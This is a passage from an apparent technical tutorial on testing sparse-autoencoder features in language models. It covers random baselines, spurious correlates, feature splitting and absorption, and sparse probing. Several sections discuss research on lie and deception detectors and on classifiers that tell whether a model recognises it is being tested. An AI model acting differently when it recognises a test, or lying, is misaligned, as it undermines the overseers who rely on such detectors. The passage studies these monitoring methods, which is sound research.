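One feature from an untrained model fires on the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". In untrained models, features that fired on many different tokens tended to have poor descriptions, and only the trained model had some that fitted their descriptions well.

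This supports a commenter's argument in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* that the scores are similar because single-token features are the easiest to describe, and untrained models have plenty of them. An average over 100 features gives a feature for "lat" the same weight as one for an abstract idea. Heap and colleagues agree that their result is about the scores, and they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

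Averages over concepts can hide differences too. Korznikov and colleagues' probing score combines professions, product reviews, natural languages, programming languages and news topics. An average gap of 0.03 could come from a gap of 0.15 on one of these and none on the other four. So neither study can be used to predict how a baseline would do on a particular concept such as sycophancy.

### Why a random network keeps the structure of its input

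An untrained network is a poor model of language, but it does not erase its input. Suppose that the input is a sum of a few sparse ingredients, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ says which ingredients are present and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

A random linear map gives each sparse component of the input a new direction, which an SAE can be trained to find. Real networks are not purely linear, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through a small random network with a non-linear step. Its output was easy to reconstruct from few features, even when the input had no sparse structure. Random networks may therefore create some apparent sparsity as well as preserve sparsity already in the input. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results on language.

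An SAE trained on an untrained network may be describing that network correctly, but a good score is not evidence that the model learned the concept.

Simon and Zou shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their protein model, trained new SAEs on the result and repeated their search for features that match labelled concepts. No feature of the shuffled model passed their F1 test for any Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds responded strongly to individual amino acids.

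The value of the comparison depends on the concept. In the trained model, the best feature for the amino acid glycine has an F1 of 0.995. The model receives glycine as an input symbol, so even this score is little evidence of learning. A much lower F1 for a binding site would be stronger evidence, because the shuffled model had no feature for binding sites.

### Testing against alternative computations

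*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making such comparisons routine. It treats an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, which researchers should report with its uncertainty and test against explicit alternative hypotheses about the computation. Randomising all the model's weights tests whether the architecture and the input are enough to produce the result. Keeping the token vectors and randomising the rest tests whether the information was already in those vectors. Randomising one block of layers tests whether that block matters, and using a partly trained model shows whether the result appears early in training.

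The test uses the same formula as label shuffling, with random networks in place of shuffled labels. If the real network beats all of 20 random ones, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The paper applies the test to linear classifiers trained on whole activity vectors:

- **Sentiment of film reviews:** Every layer of BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than 100 randomly initialised copies of the network.
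- **Parts of speech:** Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies.
- **Location of places:** The token vectors of Pythia-160M already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained model's final layers were clearly better than the random ones.

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result. The classifiers used 1,000 sentences and averaged over each sentence's tokens, and individual words reveal much about whether a review is favourable. A test set with phrases such as "not as great as they claim" would give the trained network more chance to do better.

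An explanation that beats a random network may still not be the only one that fits. The paper's larger point is that several incompatible explanations often fit equally well, and it recommends reporting all of them. If three features have nearly equal held-out scores, for example, the researcher should report all three instead of calling the first one "the sycophancy feature". The paper exempts exploratory work, so a researcher who only wants ideas about where to look can skip these tests.

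### A protocol for one concept

For a single concept, the researcher can run an identical search over the trained SAE and four alternatives:

1. **Raw neurons.** Use the individual numbers of the activity vector, counting each one twice, since a low value may signal the concept as well as a high one. This tests whether the search needs an SAE at all.
2. **Random directions.** Project the activity onto random directions and set thresholds so that they fire as often as the SAE's features. This tests whether the encoder had to learn anything.
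3. **An SAE with a frozen decoder.** Train it on the same data for the same time. This tests whether the feature directions had to be learned.
4. **An SAE on an untrained model.** Randomise the model's weights and train the SAE as before. This tests whether the model had to learn anything.

Each search should use the same texts, pooling rule and ranking statistic. The researcher picks the top-ranked candidate from each search on the selection set, scores these candidates on the same held-out texts and reports the differences between their scores. Resampling whole texts gives an uncertainty range for each difference, and repeating the random alternatives with several seeds shows how much their scores vary.

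The sets being compared must have the same number of candidates because a larger set has more chances to contain a good feature. In Simon and Zou's best layers, 55 times as many features as neurons passed the F1 test, but each layer had 32 times as many features as neurons. The pass rates were 25% for features and 14% for neurons.

Random directions and new SAEs can have as many candidates as the trained SAE, but the number of neurons is fixed. The fair comparison is with random samples of the SAE's features. If $k$ is the number of neuron candidates and $m$ the size of the dictionary, the average held-out score of the winner from such a sample is

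$$\sum_{j=1}^{m-k+1} h_j\,\binom{m-j}{k-1}\bigg/\binom{m}{k}$$

where $h_j$ is the held-out score of the feature that ranked $j$-th on the selection set. This comparison is hard on the SAE. With 4,608 neuron candidates and 73,728 features, the top-ranked feature is in only one sample in 16, so an SAE with a single excellent feature gets little credit for it. It is best to report the full-dictionary score as well.

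Baselines should also match the SAE's sparsity. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which applies SAEs to a model of patients' disease histories, compares the SAE with thresholded neurons and random dictionaries. The SAE averaged 18.3 active features and the alternatives about 14, so the paper notes that the comparison does not establish an advantage for the SAE at equal sparsity.

Here are invented held-out MCC scores for two concepts, with 16,384 candidates in each search:

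| Candidates | Contains a word of praise | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| SAE with a frozen decoder | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Random directions | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| SAE on an untrained model | 0.89 | 0.30 |

For words of praise, the SAE's training helps a great deal, since random directions score 0.22 lower. The model's training matters little, since the untrained model scores only 0.01 lower. The feature is still a good detector, but its score is not evidence that the model learned to represent praise. For sycophancy, the gap of 0.30 over the untrained model shows that the winning feature relies on something the model learned, though this could be a correlate of sycophancy, such as the style of an advice column.

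A small gap between a trained SAE and a random one can also mean that the trained SAE needs more training. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes runs with limited compute in which reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving, but the similarity between feature directions from different seeds was still within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries.

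Testing random directions and neurons takes almost no computing time once the researcher has stored the model's activity. Each of the other alternatives requires training a new SAE, which took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Training one frozen-decoder SAE and one SAE on an untrained model would therefore take about a day. A p-value below 0.05 against untrained models requires at least 20 of them, each with its own SAE, which would take about ten days on the same processor.

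## Features that respond to something accompanying the concept

A correlate match depends on two associations. The feature has to respond to the correlate, and the correlate has to be more common in texts that contain the concept. Suppose a cue, such as the word "Wait", is either present or absent in each text, and a feature responds to the cue and to nothing else. Its correlation with the label is then

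$$r_{\text{feature, label}} = r_{\text{feature, cue}} \times r_{\text{cue, label}}$$

If the two correlations on the right are 0.9 and 0.6, the feature has a correlation of 0.54 with a concept it does not respond to. Collecting more texts in the same way does not change this correlation and only lowers the p-value. For example, a correlation of 0.30 has a p-value of about 0.002 with 100 texts and below $10^{-20}$ with 1,000. The first correlation on the right is a property of the model and the SAE, but the second depends on how the researcher built the labelled set, so the researcher can change it.

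### How correlates enter a labelled set

Topic is the most obvious thing that can accompany a concept. If the texts labelled as reasoning are all mathematics and the others come from the web, any feature that responds to equations will separate the two groups.

Format can also accompany the concept. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined classifiers that use a model's activations to tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. Researchers usually train these classifiers on benchmark questions and chat messages, which also differ in layout and length. Devbunova first matched the lengths, because the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the chat messages 113. A linear classifier on Llama-3.1-8B then separated the two sets almost perfectly. But when another model rewrote the chat messages as benchmark-style questions,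 the classifier labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect.

The instructions given to the model can also reveal the label. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models. Half the answers were true, and half were given in the role of someone who denies basic facts, such as a flat-earther. The system prompt assigns the role, so it predicts the label perfectly in such data, and a detector can score well by recognising the role.

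A less obvious correlate of the concept is who wrote the text, since researchers often have a model write the positive examples and take the negatives from human text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) shows that SAE features carry a lot of information about the writer. Using features from ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, its classifiers distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.97 on four test sets, three of which differed from the training data. These classifiers combine many features, but a search for one concept covers the same features, so one that tracks the writer could rank highly.

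*Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature spuriously correlated with a concept if the feature predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it. A spurious correlate under this definition, such as "wait", can still be a normal part of how people express the concept.

### The search for reasoning features

Ma and colleagues ran the usual search for reasoning features and then tried to refute the results. Leavitt and Morcos had called for this kind of work in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), arguing that striking examples of what a single unit responds to are persuasive whether or not they are representative. Ma and colleagues count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

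- It is much more active on text that involves reasoning than on other text.
- It stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning.
- It stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

The reasoning texts came from two collections with written-out reasoning, one of difficult mathematics problems and one of general questions. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large general collection. The researchers took 1,000 texts from each and cut them to 64 tokens. A candidate had to reach the minimum Cohen's $d$ and AUROC given earlier and have a p-value of at most 0.01 after a Bonferroni correction, so few of those that passed can be chance matches. Of these, the researchers kept the 100 with the highest $d$.

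They did this in 22 configurations. The 14 main ones pair each of seven model layers with each of the two reasoning collections. Six more use other models, and two use other ranking statistics. In the main configurations, the top 100 features had an average $d$ between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the configuration, which would normally be taken as evidence that the search had succeeded.

### Inserting a few tokens

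The first test checks the second criterion. For each candidate, the researchers listed the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active in the reasoning texts. They inserted three of these tokens, two phrases of two tokens or one phrase of three into ordinary text, in eight ways. They compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and classified the candidate by the way of inserting them that had the largest effect. The table totals the results for the 1,400 candidates in the main configurations.

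| Effect of insertion | Criterion | Candidates | Range across configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $d \ge 0.8$, $p < 0.01$ | 614 (44%) | 23% to 66% |
| Medium | $d$ from 0.5 to 0.8, $p < 0.01$ | 167 (12%) | 6% to 16% |
| Small | $d$ from 0.2 to 0.5, $p < 0.05$ | 255 (18%) | 14% to 25% |
| Negligible | $d < 0.2$ or $p \ge 0.05$ | 364 (26%) | 10% to 55% |

Including small effects, insertion raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the configuration. The ranking statistic made little difference. In one configuration, the figure was 95% with AUROC and 96% with a ratio of firing frequencies. The model mattered more. In two older Gemma 2 models, 43% to 56% of candidates reacted to insertion, but at most 8% reacted strongly.

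Ma and colleagues also compared activation sizes in the main configuration with the fewest reactions. The mean was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, and they describe the last two as parity. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by this measure the inserted words produced less than half the response to reasoning text.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

The second test covered up to 20 of the unaffected candidates from each main configuration, 248 in all. Google's Gemini 3 Pro used the texts and tokens that activated a feature to propose what pattern the feature responds to. In each round, it then wrote five texts that contained the proposed pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning texts that had strongly activated the feature.

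A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced at least half of the feature's maximum activation on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted against the feature if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after three counterexamples of each kind or after ten rounds, and Gemini then gave a verdict. It classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, and was highly confident that 236 respond to something else. None of the 126 features tested in the other configurations was classified as a genuine reasoning feature either.

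Some features from Gemma-3-4B illustrate what the search had found:

- Feature 163 responds to a stated purpose followed by ordered steps, and it fires on directions for crossing a mountain pass.
- Feature 13118 responds to handling things "separately" or "individually", and it fires on instructions for ironing shirts.
- Feature 1123 responds to adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly" near "I first", and it fires on an account of stocking a break room.

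Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment on Gemma-3-12B, adding each of the three top-ranked features at twice its maximum activation. Accuracy on competition mathematics was 26.7% without steering, and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with it. On multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The two lowest science scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so such a large intervention probably disrupted the model's answers in general. The experiment is weak evidence about what the features represent, and the researchers treat it as supplementary.

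### Why a sparsity penalty may favour cues

Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such results. Suppose the model's activity during reasoning has two parts. One is a cue of strength $a$ that always points in the same direction. The other, of overall strength $b$, varies from text to text and spreads evenly over $m$ dimensions, because there are many ways to carry out and phrase the same reasoning.

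In their simplified SAE, with one feature for the cue and one for each of the $m$ dimensions, the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ takes $\lambda/2$ off the size of every coefficient and sets it to zero if nothing is left. The cue pays this once. The varied part consists of many small coefficients, and most of them disappear. The expected share of its energy (squared length) that survives is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

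For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The cue keeps 56% of its energy. The varied part keeps 42% if it spreads over 4 dimensions, 8% over 25 and 0.2% over 100. They prove a similar result for TopK. If at most 10 features can be active, the variation keeps at most 17% of its energy when it covers 1,000 dimensions.

The argument assumes that reasoning is spread out, with no stable direction of its own. If a model had a direction for "an earlier step was wrong", the penalty would preserve it as easily as a direction for a word. The theorem therefore explains how an autoencoder could learn a feature for a cue instead of for reasoning, but experiments are needed to test the assumption. The researchers call the theory motivational.

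### How far the conclusion reaches

Both tests are selective, which could make features look worse than they are. Taking the largest of eight effects matters little for features that do not react at all, because with 500 texts in each group, the chance that any of the eight reaches 0.2 by luck is about 0.6%. It matters more near the 0.2 threshold. A feature with a true effect of 0.1 for every way of inserting tokens would count as reacting up to 38% of the time. This objection does not apply to the large effects. However, the comparison was with unaltered text, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the text. Inserting three unrelated words would show how much.

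The repeated search for counterexamples could also reject a good feature. Suppose a feature responds wrongly to one in ten of the texts written to make it fail. Ten rounds produce 50 texts of each kind, and there is an 89% chance that at least three of the 50 would succeed. However, Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and 75% of those searches finished within two rounds. A feature with a one-in-ten error rate would have less than a 1% chance of failing that quickly on both kinds of text, so counterexamples were easy to find for most of the features.

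The counterexamples are more open to dispute. In one reasoning text, the writer works out in the first person that a problem about stickers calls for subtraction, while the paraphrase simply explains the calculation. In another, the writer describes how they chose an answer about trends in AI, while the paraphrase states the trends. Both paraphrases removed the deliberation as well as changing the wording, so a feature for deliberation should stop activating. Some of the texts treated as non-reasoning are also doubtful, such as one in which the writer plans a book review step by step. Gemini wrote the texts and also gave the verdict. Running the same procedure on a feature with a well-established meaning would show whether any feature can pass.

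The criteria also exclude features that respond to both a cue and the concept. Inserting certain words is enough to raise a feature's activation, but the feature could also respond to reasoning that lacks those words. Ma and colleagues accept that such mixed features may exist and that reasoning may be spread over many features.

The study's main limitation is how it chose candidate features. It ranked features on uncontrolled data and applied the controls afterwards, so the top 100 were the features whose scores were most likely to be raised by correlates of reasoning. A feature that follows reasoning but fires less often could have ranked 300th and gone untested. The 64-token texts add to the problem because they hold only a few sentences, which favours features for turns of phrase. The study is strong evidence that the standard search does not find reasoning features, but much weaker evidence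 that SAEs contain none.

### Reports of features that do track reasoning

Earlier studies reported that steering with supposed reasoning features makes a model reason for longer. Ma and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require a reasoning feature. Steering with a feature for "wait" makes the model write "wait" more often, and after that word it usually reconsiders what it has written.

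Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) suppressed the three features with the largest total activation while a DeepSeek model worked on mathematics problems. The model's formula typesetting and the boxed format of its answers deteriorated. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* concludes that reasoning and how it is expressed are tightly coupled. The result is equally consistent with the features responding mainly to form. Choosing features by total activation also tends to select ones that are active on almost everything.

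Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a more direct challenge in *Beyond Token Scale*. Their modified SAE, the Mean-Chunk SAE, averages the model's activity over 32 to 512 tokens before encoding it, so a single word carries less weight. They searched for five narrower concepts in Qwen3.5-9B, including backtracking, which means revising an earlier choice after an obstacle or new information. For each concept, they selected one feature using 400 passages and set its threshold so that it fired on at most 5% of ordinary documents. They then tested it on 100 other passages and on two new versions of each, one that kept the backtracking without the cue words and one that kept cue words without any backtracking.

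The Mean-Chunk feature recognised 66% of the backtracking passages that had no cue words, while the features from two ordinary, token-level SAEs recognised fewer than 5%. The token-level result supports Ma and colleagues' findings in a different model. The Mean-Chunk result suggests that a single feature can follow a kind of reasoning across different wordings, at least when the concept is narrow and the SAE sees a longer stretch of text.

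The comparison favours the new design because the passages with cue words but no backtracking contained the words that triggered the token-level features, while the Mean-Chunk feature was never tested against its own triggers. The results also depend on the scoring rule. When Wang and colleagues pooled one token-level SAE's activations over the same stretches of text, its feature rejected 24 percentage points more of the cue-only passages but detected 31 points fewer of the original ones.

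### Making the cue uninformative

A feature that responds only to the cue scores zero if the cue is equally common in positives and negatives, because the second factor in the formula at the start of this section is then zero. The researcher can achieve this with equal numbers of four kinds of text:

| | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Concept present** | Reasoning that contains "wait" | Reasoning without the word |
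| **Concept absent** | A note asking someone to wait | Ordinary text without the word |

Devbunova trained a second classifier on data that included tests and ordinary prompts in both formats. It mislabelled 7.2% of the rewritten chat messages, down from 94.5%, and recognised all of the conversational test prompts. Some of this success may come from the classifier learning to recognise the prompts' sources, because the conversational test prompts all came from one dialogue dataset and a model had written all the benchmark-style chat prompts.

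Negatives that contain the cue are the most informative of the four kinds and the ones researchers most often omit. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tested deception detectors on harmless falsehoods, including sarcasm, wrong answers given on request, and deceptive lines that the model had to recite or translate. The detectors often raised false alarms.

Researchers can go further and use examples where the concept and its correlate conflict. Von Klinski and colleagues asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared detectors' scores for a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". A detector that tracks whether the model followed instructions rates the wrong answer as more truthful. One similar test puts truth in conflict with how likely the model is to give an answer, and another with what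 the assigned character believes. Each of the eight existing detectors failed at least one of the three tests.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two texts that differ only in the concept. For each pair, the researcher subtracts a feature's activation on one text from its activation on the other, then ranks features by the average difference divided by the spread of the differences. Topic, length and writer cancel out if both texts share them.

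Paired prompts don't control for other differences within each pair. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts matched for style, length and topic, with one prompt presented as a test and the other as a request for help. The test versions openly mention a benchmark or test, so a feature for the word "benchmark" would pass the comparison. A model that rewrites text can also change more than intended. In CLiF, for example, the style shifts between levels of sycophancy.

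Features can still match by chance when texts are compared in pairs. With 16 pairs and 16,384 features that change at random, about one search in four would find an unrelated feature that rises in all 16. A few hundred pairs are safer. People should also read a sample of the pairs to check that the rewrite changed the concept and little else, and a sample of any paraphrases to check that the concept is still there.

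### A correlation that vanishes within groups

When the researcher cannot write new texts, it often helps to score features separately within groups that share the correlate. In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 replies come from the flattering recipe forum described earlier, and 600 come from a technical forum where flattery is rare. Feature A responds to cooking, and feature B responds to flattery.

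| Replies | Number | A fires | B fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe forum, sycophantic | 320 | 288 (90%) | 160 (50%) |
| Recipe forum, other | 80 | 72 (90%) | 4 (5%) |
| Technical forum, sycophantic | 60 | 3 (5%) | 30 (50%) |
| Technical forum, other | 540 | 27 (5%) | 27 (5%) |

Over all the replies, A fires on 77% of the sycophantic ones and 16% of the others. The MCC is 0.60 for A and 0.53 for B, so the cooking feature ranks first. Its score is the product of its correlation with the forum (0.85) and the forum's correlation with sycophancy (0.71). Within each forum, A fires equally often on sycophantic and other replies:

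| MCC | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Recipe forum | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Technical forum | 0.00 | 0.46 |

Ranking by the average of the within-group scores, or by the lowest of them, puts B first. For a correlate without natural groups, such as length, the researcher can divide the texts into bands or compute a partial correlation:

$$r_{fy\cdot c} = \frac{r_{fy} - r_{fc}\,r_{cy}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{fc}^2)(1-r_{cy}^2)}}$$

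Here $f$ is the feature, $y$ the label and $c$ the correlate. With the forum as the correlate, the partial correlation is 0 for A and 0.40 for B.

Each group needs enough positives and negatives. The smallest cells here hold 60 and 80 replies, so the within-group scores are less precise than a score computed on all 1,000. If every sycophantic reply came from the recipe forum, the technical forum would have no within-group score. The researcher also has to know about the correlate and record it. Some correlates are part of the concept. Comparing only replies with equal amounts of praise would remove much of what people mean by sycophancy, and a good feature would score poorly along with the bad ones.

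### Transfer to a differently built dataset

A second dataset, collected differently, can expose correlates that nobody thought of. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), lie detectors trained on direct lies without context had AUROC scores of 0.12 to 0.16 on a dataset of lies about the model's own knowledge. Scores so far below 0.5 mean that the detectors relied on something strongly associated with lying in both datasets, but in opposite directions.

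Good transfer is less conclusive, because two datasets can share a correlate of the concept. Dugan and colleagues' classifiers carried over well to new collections of AI-written text. If a language model wrote the positive examples in both datasets, a feature for AI-written prose will also transfer well.

Comparing two rankings takes less work than building a new test. In the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features for the mathematics collection and the top 100 for general questions had only 11 to 32 in common, depending on the layer. Two random lists from a dictionary of 16,384 would share fewer than one on average, so chance does not explain the overlap, but most features in each list were specific to one collection. The shared features were not reasoning features either. Ma and colleagues examined those that had not reacted to inserted tokens and found features for mathematical notation,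 formal connecting phrases and remarks about one's own thinking.

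## Concepts spread over several features

A feature can pass every check described so far and still miss many of the texts that contain the concept. SAE training does not require one feature per concept, so a dictionary may divide a concept among several features. In feature splitting, narrower features each cover a recognisable part of the concept. In feature absorption, a general feature covers most of the concept but does not fire on certain examples, where a more specific feature fires instead.

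### First letters as a test case

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting and absorption using the first letter of a token, a concept whose labels are certain. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed words with their first letters and ended with a new word, then recorded the model's activity at that word. For each letter, they trained a supervised probe, a classifier that learns from labels and reads the model's activity directly. The probes were logistic regressions, trained on 80% of the tokens and tested on the rest.

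They then took the SAE feature whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe. Choosing the feature that best classified the tokens instead gave nearly identical results. They repeated this for the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and no SAE matched the probes' average F1.

The letter features had high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, the average number of features that fire on a token, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, but the best L0 differed from letter to letter. The top feature for a concept may therefore look narrow in one SAE and broad in another trained on the same layer.

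### Splitting

In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". A classifier using both had an F1 about 0.08 higher than one using only the better feature. Each further feature added less than 0.01. For the letter N, even the second feature added less than 0.01. Chanin and colleagues count a feature as part of a split if adding it raises F1 by more than 0.03.

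Splitting lowers recall without lowering precision. If 70% of the L tokens are lowercase and the lowercase feature fires on all of them and nothing else, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.7. A researcher who ranks features by precision would see a perfect score and not notice that the feature misses the other 30% of the tokens. Splitting does little harm once the researcher has found all the parts, and separate features for capital and lowercase letters may even be more useful than one feature for both.

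### Absorption

In another SAE, feature 6510 fired on most tokens starting with S and had an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that token correctly. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly. It therefore added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's activity.

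Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by removing features one at a time and measuring how much the model still preferred S to the other letters. Removing feature 1085 had a far larger effect than removing any other feature. After they took the "starts with S" component out of feature 1085's direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the direction of a general concept and $\mathbf{s}$ that of a specific one, such as "starts with S" and "short". Both have length 1, they are perpendicular, and $\mathbf{s}$ never occurs without $\mathbf{g}$. Chanin and colleagues consider SAEs with these encoder weights and decoder directions, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

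| Feature | Encoder weights | Decoder direction | Activation when both are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | $\mathbf{g} - \delta\mathbf{s}$ | $\mathbf{g}$ | $1-\delta$ |
| Specific | $\mathbf{s}$ | $\mathbf{s} + \delta\mathbf{g}$ | $1$ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the average sum of the activations is

$$p_{\text{both}}(2-\delta) + p_{\text{general only}}$$

which is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the general feature is silent whenever the specific one fires. Some SAEs instead multiply each activation by the length of the feature's direction. The cost when both are present is then $(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls, from 2 to 1.41. In artificial data, absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no penalty but can use the freed place for another feature.

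Absorption can be partial. In one artificial dataset, the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general feature fired at 0.67 when both concepts were present and at 1.00 when only the general one was. With a firing threshold of 0.8, the general feature would be counted as not firing when both were present. It also fires more weakly on examples that contain more of what it represents, so it could fail an ordering filter on graded labels.

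Absorption lowers recall too, but its misses fall on particular words or subtopics. A feature with an overall recall of 0.95 may miss every single "short", and its recall will be much lower on texts where that word is common. Absorption is also harder to repair. In this invented example, no feature gives false alarms, and 20 words that each make up 1% of the S tokens have absorbed the S feature:

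| Features used | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase L | 0.70 | 0.824 |
| Lowercase L and capital L | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| General S feature | 0.80 | 0.889 |
| General S feature and "short" | 0.81 | 0.895 |
| General S feature and all 20 words | 1.00 | 1.000 |

One more feature completes the split concept, but it raises the F1 of the absorbed one by only 0.006.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the main features are completely inactive and a single other feature dominates. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) include a version of this measure in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs. They report in their online summary that absorption worsened with dictionary size in all the designs they first tested, but that Matryoshka SAEs, which they added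 later, generally avoid this.

However, larger dictionaries may eventually recover the general features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on whole-text embeddings from two models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. They tested three hierarchies (word prefixes, geography and species). Some general features disappeared at middle sizes and returned in larger dictionaries, and recovery at every level of the hierarchies was best with about 65,000 or 131,000 features. These results do not directly contradict the first-letter results, because the theory requires a suitable L0 and the embeddings represent whole texts instead of tokens.

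### Sparse probing

Sparse probing measures how well a few features detect a concept together. The researcher chooses $k$ features and fits a logistic regression to their activations:

$$P(\text{concept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1a_1 + \dots + w_ka_k)}}$$

The researcher then increases $k$ and plots accuracy on held-out data. If accuracy is high at $k=1$ and stays level, one feature is enough. A jump at $k=2$ suggests that the concept is split between two features. A slow rise is consistent with absorption, or with a concept that has no features of its own. Accuracy can also rise because the added features respond to correlates of the concept, so each added feature needs the same checks as a single top-ranked feature.

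The simplest way to choose the $k$ features is to rank them individually and take the top $k$, but those may all detect the same examples. Suppose 100 of 200 replies are sycophantic. Features A and B both fire on praise for the user's work, and A fires on every reply that B fires on. Feature C fires on replies that give in to a user's false claim.

| Features | Sycophantic replies detected | False alarms | Accuracy |
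|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | 77.5% |
| B | 58 | 5 | 76.5% |
| C | 35 | 5 | 65.0% |
| A and B | 60 | 5 | 77.5% |
| A and C | 95 | 10 | 92.5% |

Ranking the features individually picks A and B, but B adds nothing to A. Choosing the pair jointly picks A and C, although C is the weakest on its own. A researcher who looked only at A and B would wrongly conclude that no small set of features covers sycophancy.

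Several methods choose features jointly. Chanin and colleagues fit a classifier to all the features with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, then keep the $k$ features with the largest weights. Baker describes two other methods. Adaptive thresholding trains a series of classifiers and keeps only the features with the largest weights at each step. Optimal sparse probing optimises over sets of features and takes far more computation. Joint selection can make the results harder to interpret. Because A and B are nearly interchangeable, a slightly different sample could lead to B being chosen instead of A, so leaving B out is not evidence that it is unrelated to sycophancy.

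### How searching over sets multiplies the candidates

Ranking the features of a 16,384-feature dictionary individually requires scoring 16,384 candidates, whatever $k$ is. Selecting features jointly means choosing among about 134 million pairs, or about $10^{19}$ sets of five. No method scores every combination, but even a step-by-step search benefits from having more combinations to choose from.

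With 100 examples and 16,384 null features, the best single feature typically has a correlation of 0.40 with the label, so it accounts for 16% of the variance. If the search then adds whichever feature best predicts the remainder, each addition accounts for roughly another 16% of what is left. After five features, the combined correlation is about

$$\sqrt{1-0.84^5} \approx 0.76$$

although none of the five has anything to do with the concept. The choice of the set and of $k$ is therefore part of the search that held-out data or label shuffling has to check.

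### How far one feature gets in practice

The probing test in SAEBench ranks features individually by mean difference, and Karvonen and colleagues use 1, 2 and 5 features. They concentrate on $k=1$ because a concept that corresponds to a single feature is the easiest to interpret. The original test has five datasets, and a later variant has 113. Chanin ran both five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features:

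| Test | Accuracy at $k=1$ | Accuracy at $k=5$ | Smallest reliable difference at $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five datasets | 0.722 | 0.852 | 0.035 |
| 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.800 | 0.004 |

Using four more features adds 13 points in one test and under 4 in the other, so the benefit depends heavily on the concepts and on how the test fits its classifiers. A gap between two single runs is unlikely to be noise if it exceeds the value in the last column. For example, the difference of 0.03 between a trained SAE and one with a frozen decoder would be too small to trust from single runs of the original test.

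The choice of $k$ can also change which SAE looks best. For four similar Matryoshka SAEs, Chanin found that the rankings at $k=1$ and $k=10$ in the original test had a correlation of −0.4.

*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a concept with both redundant and complementary features. In an SAE for a Llama 3 model, the best single feature classified the concept with 75% accuracy. Without that feature, the best remaining one still reached 70%, so the top feature was not the only one that carried the concept. Using several features together raised accuracy steeply, so the top feature alone was not enough to detect the concept well.

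### SAE probes against ordinary probes

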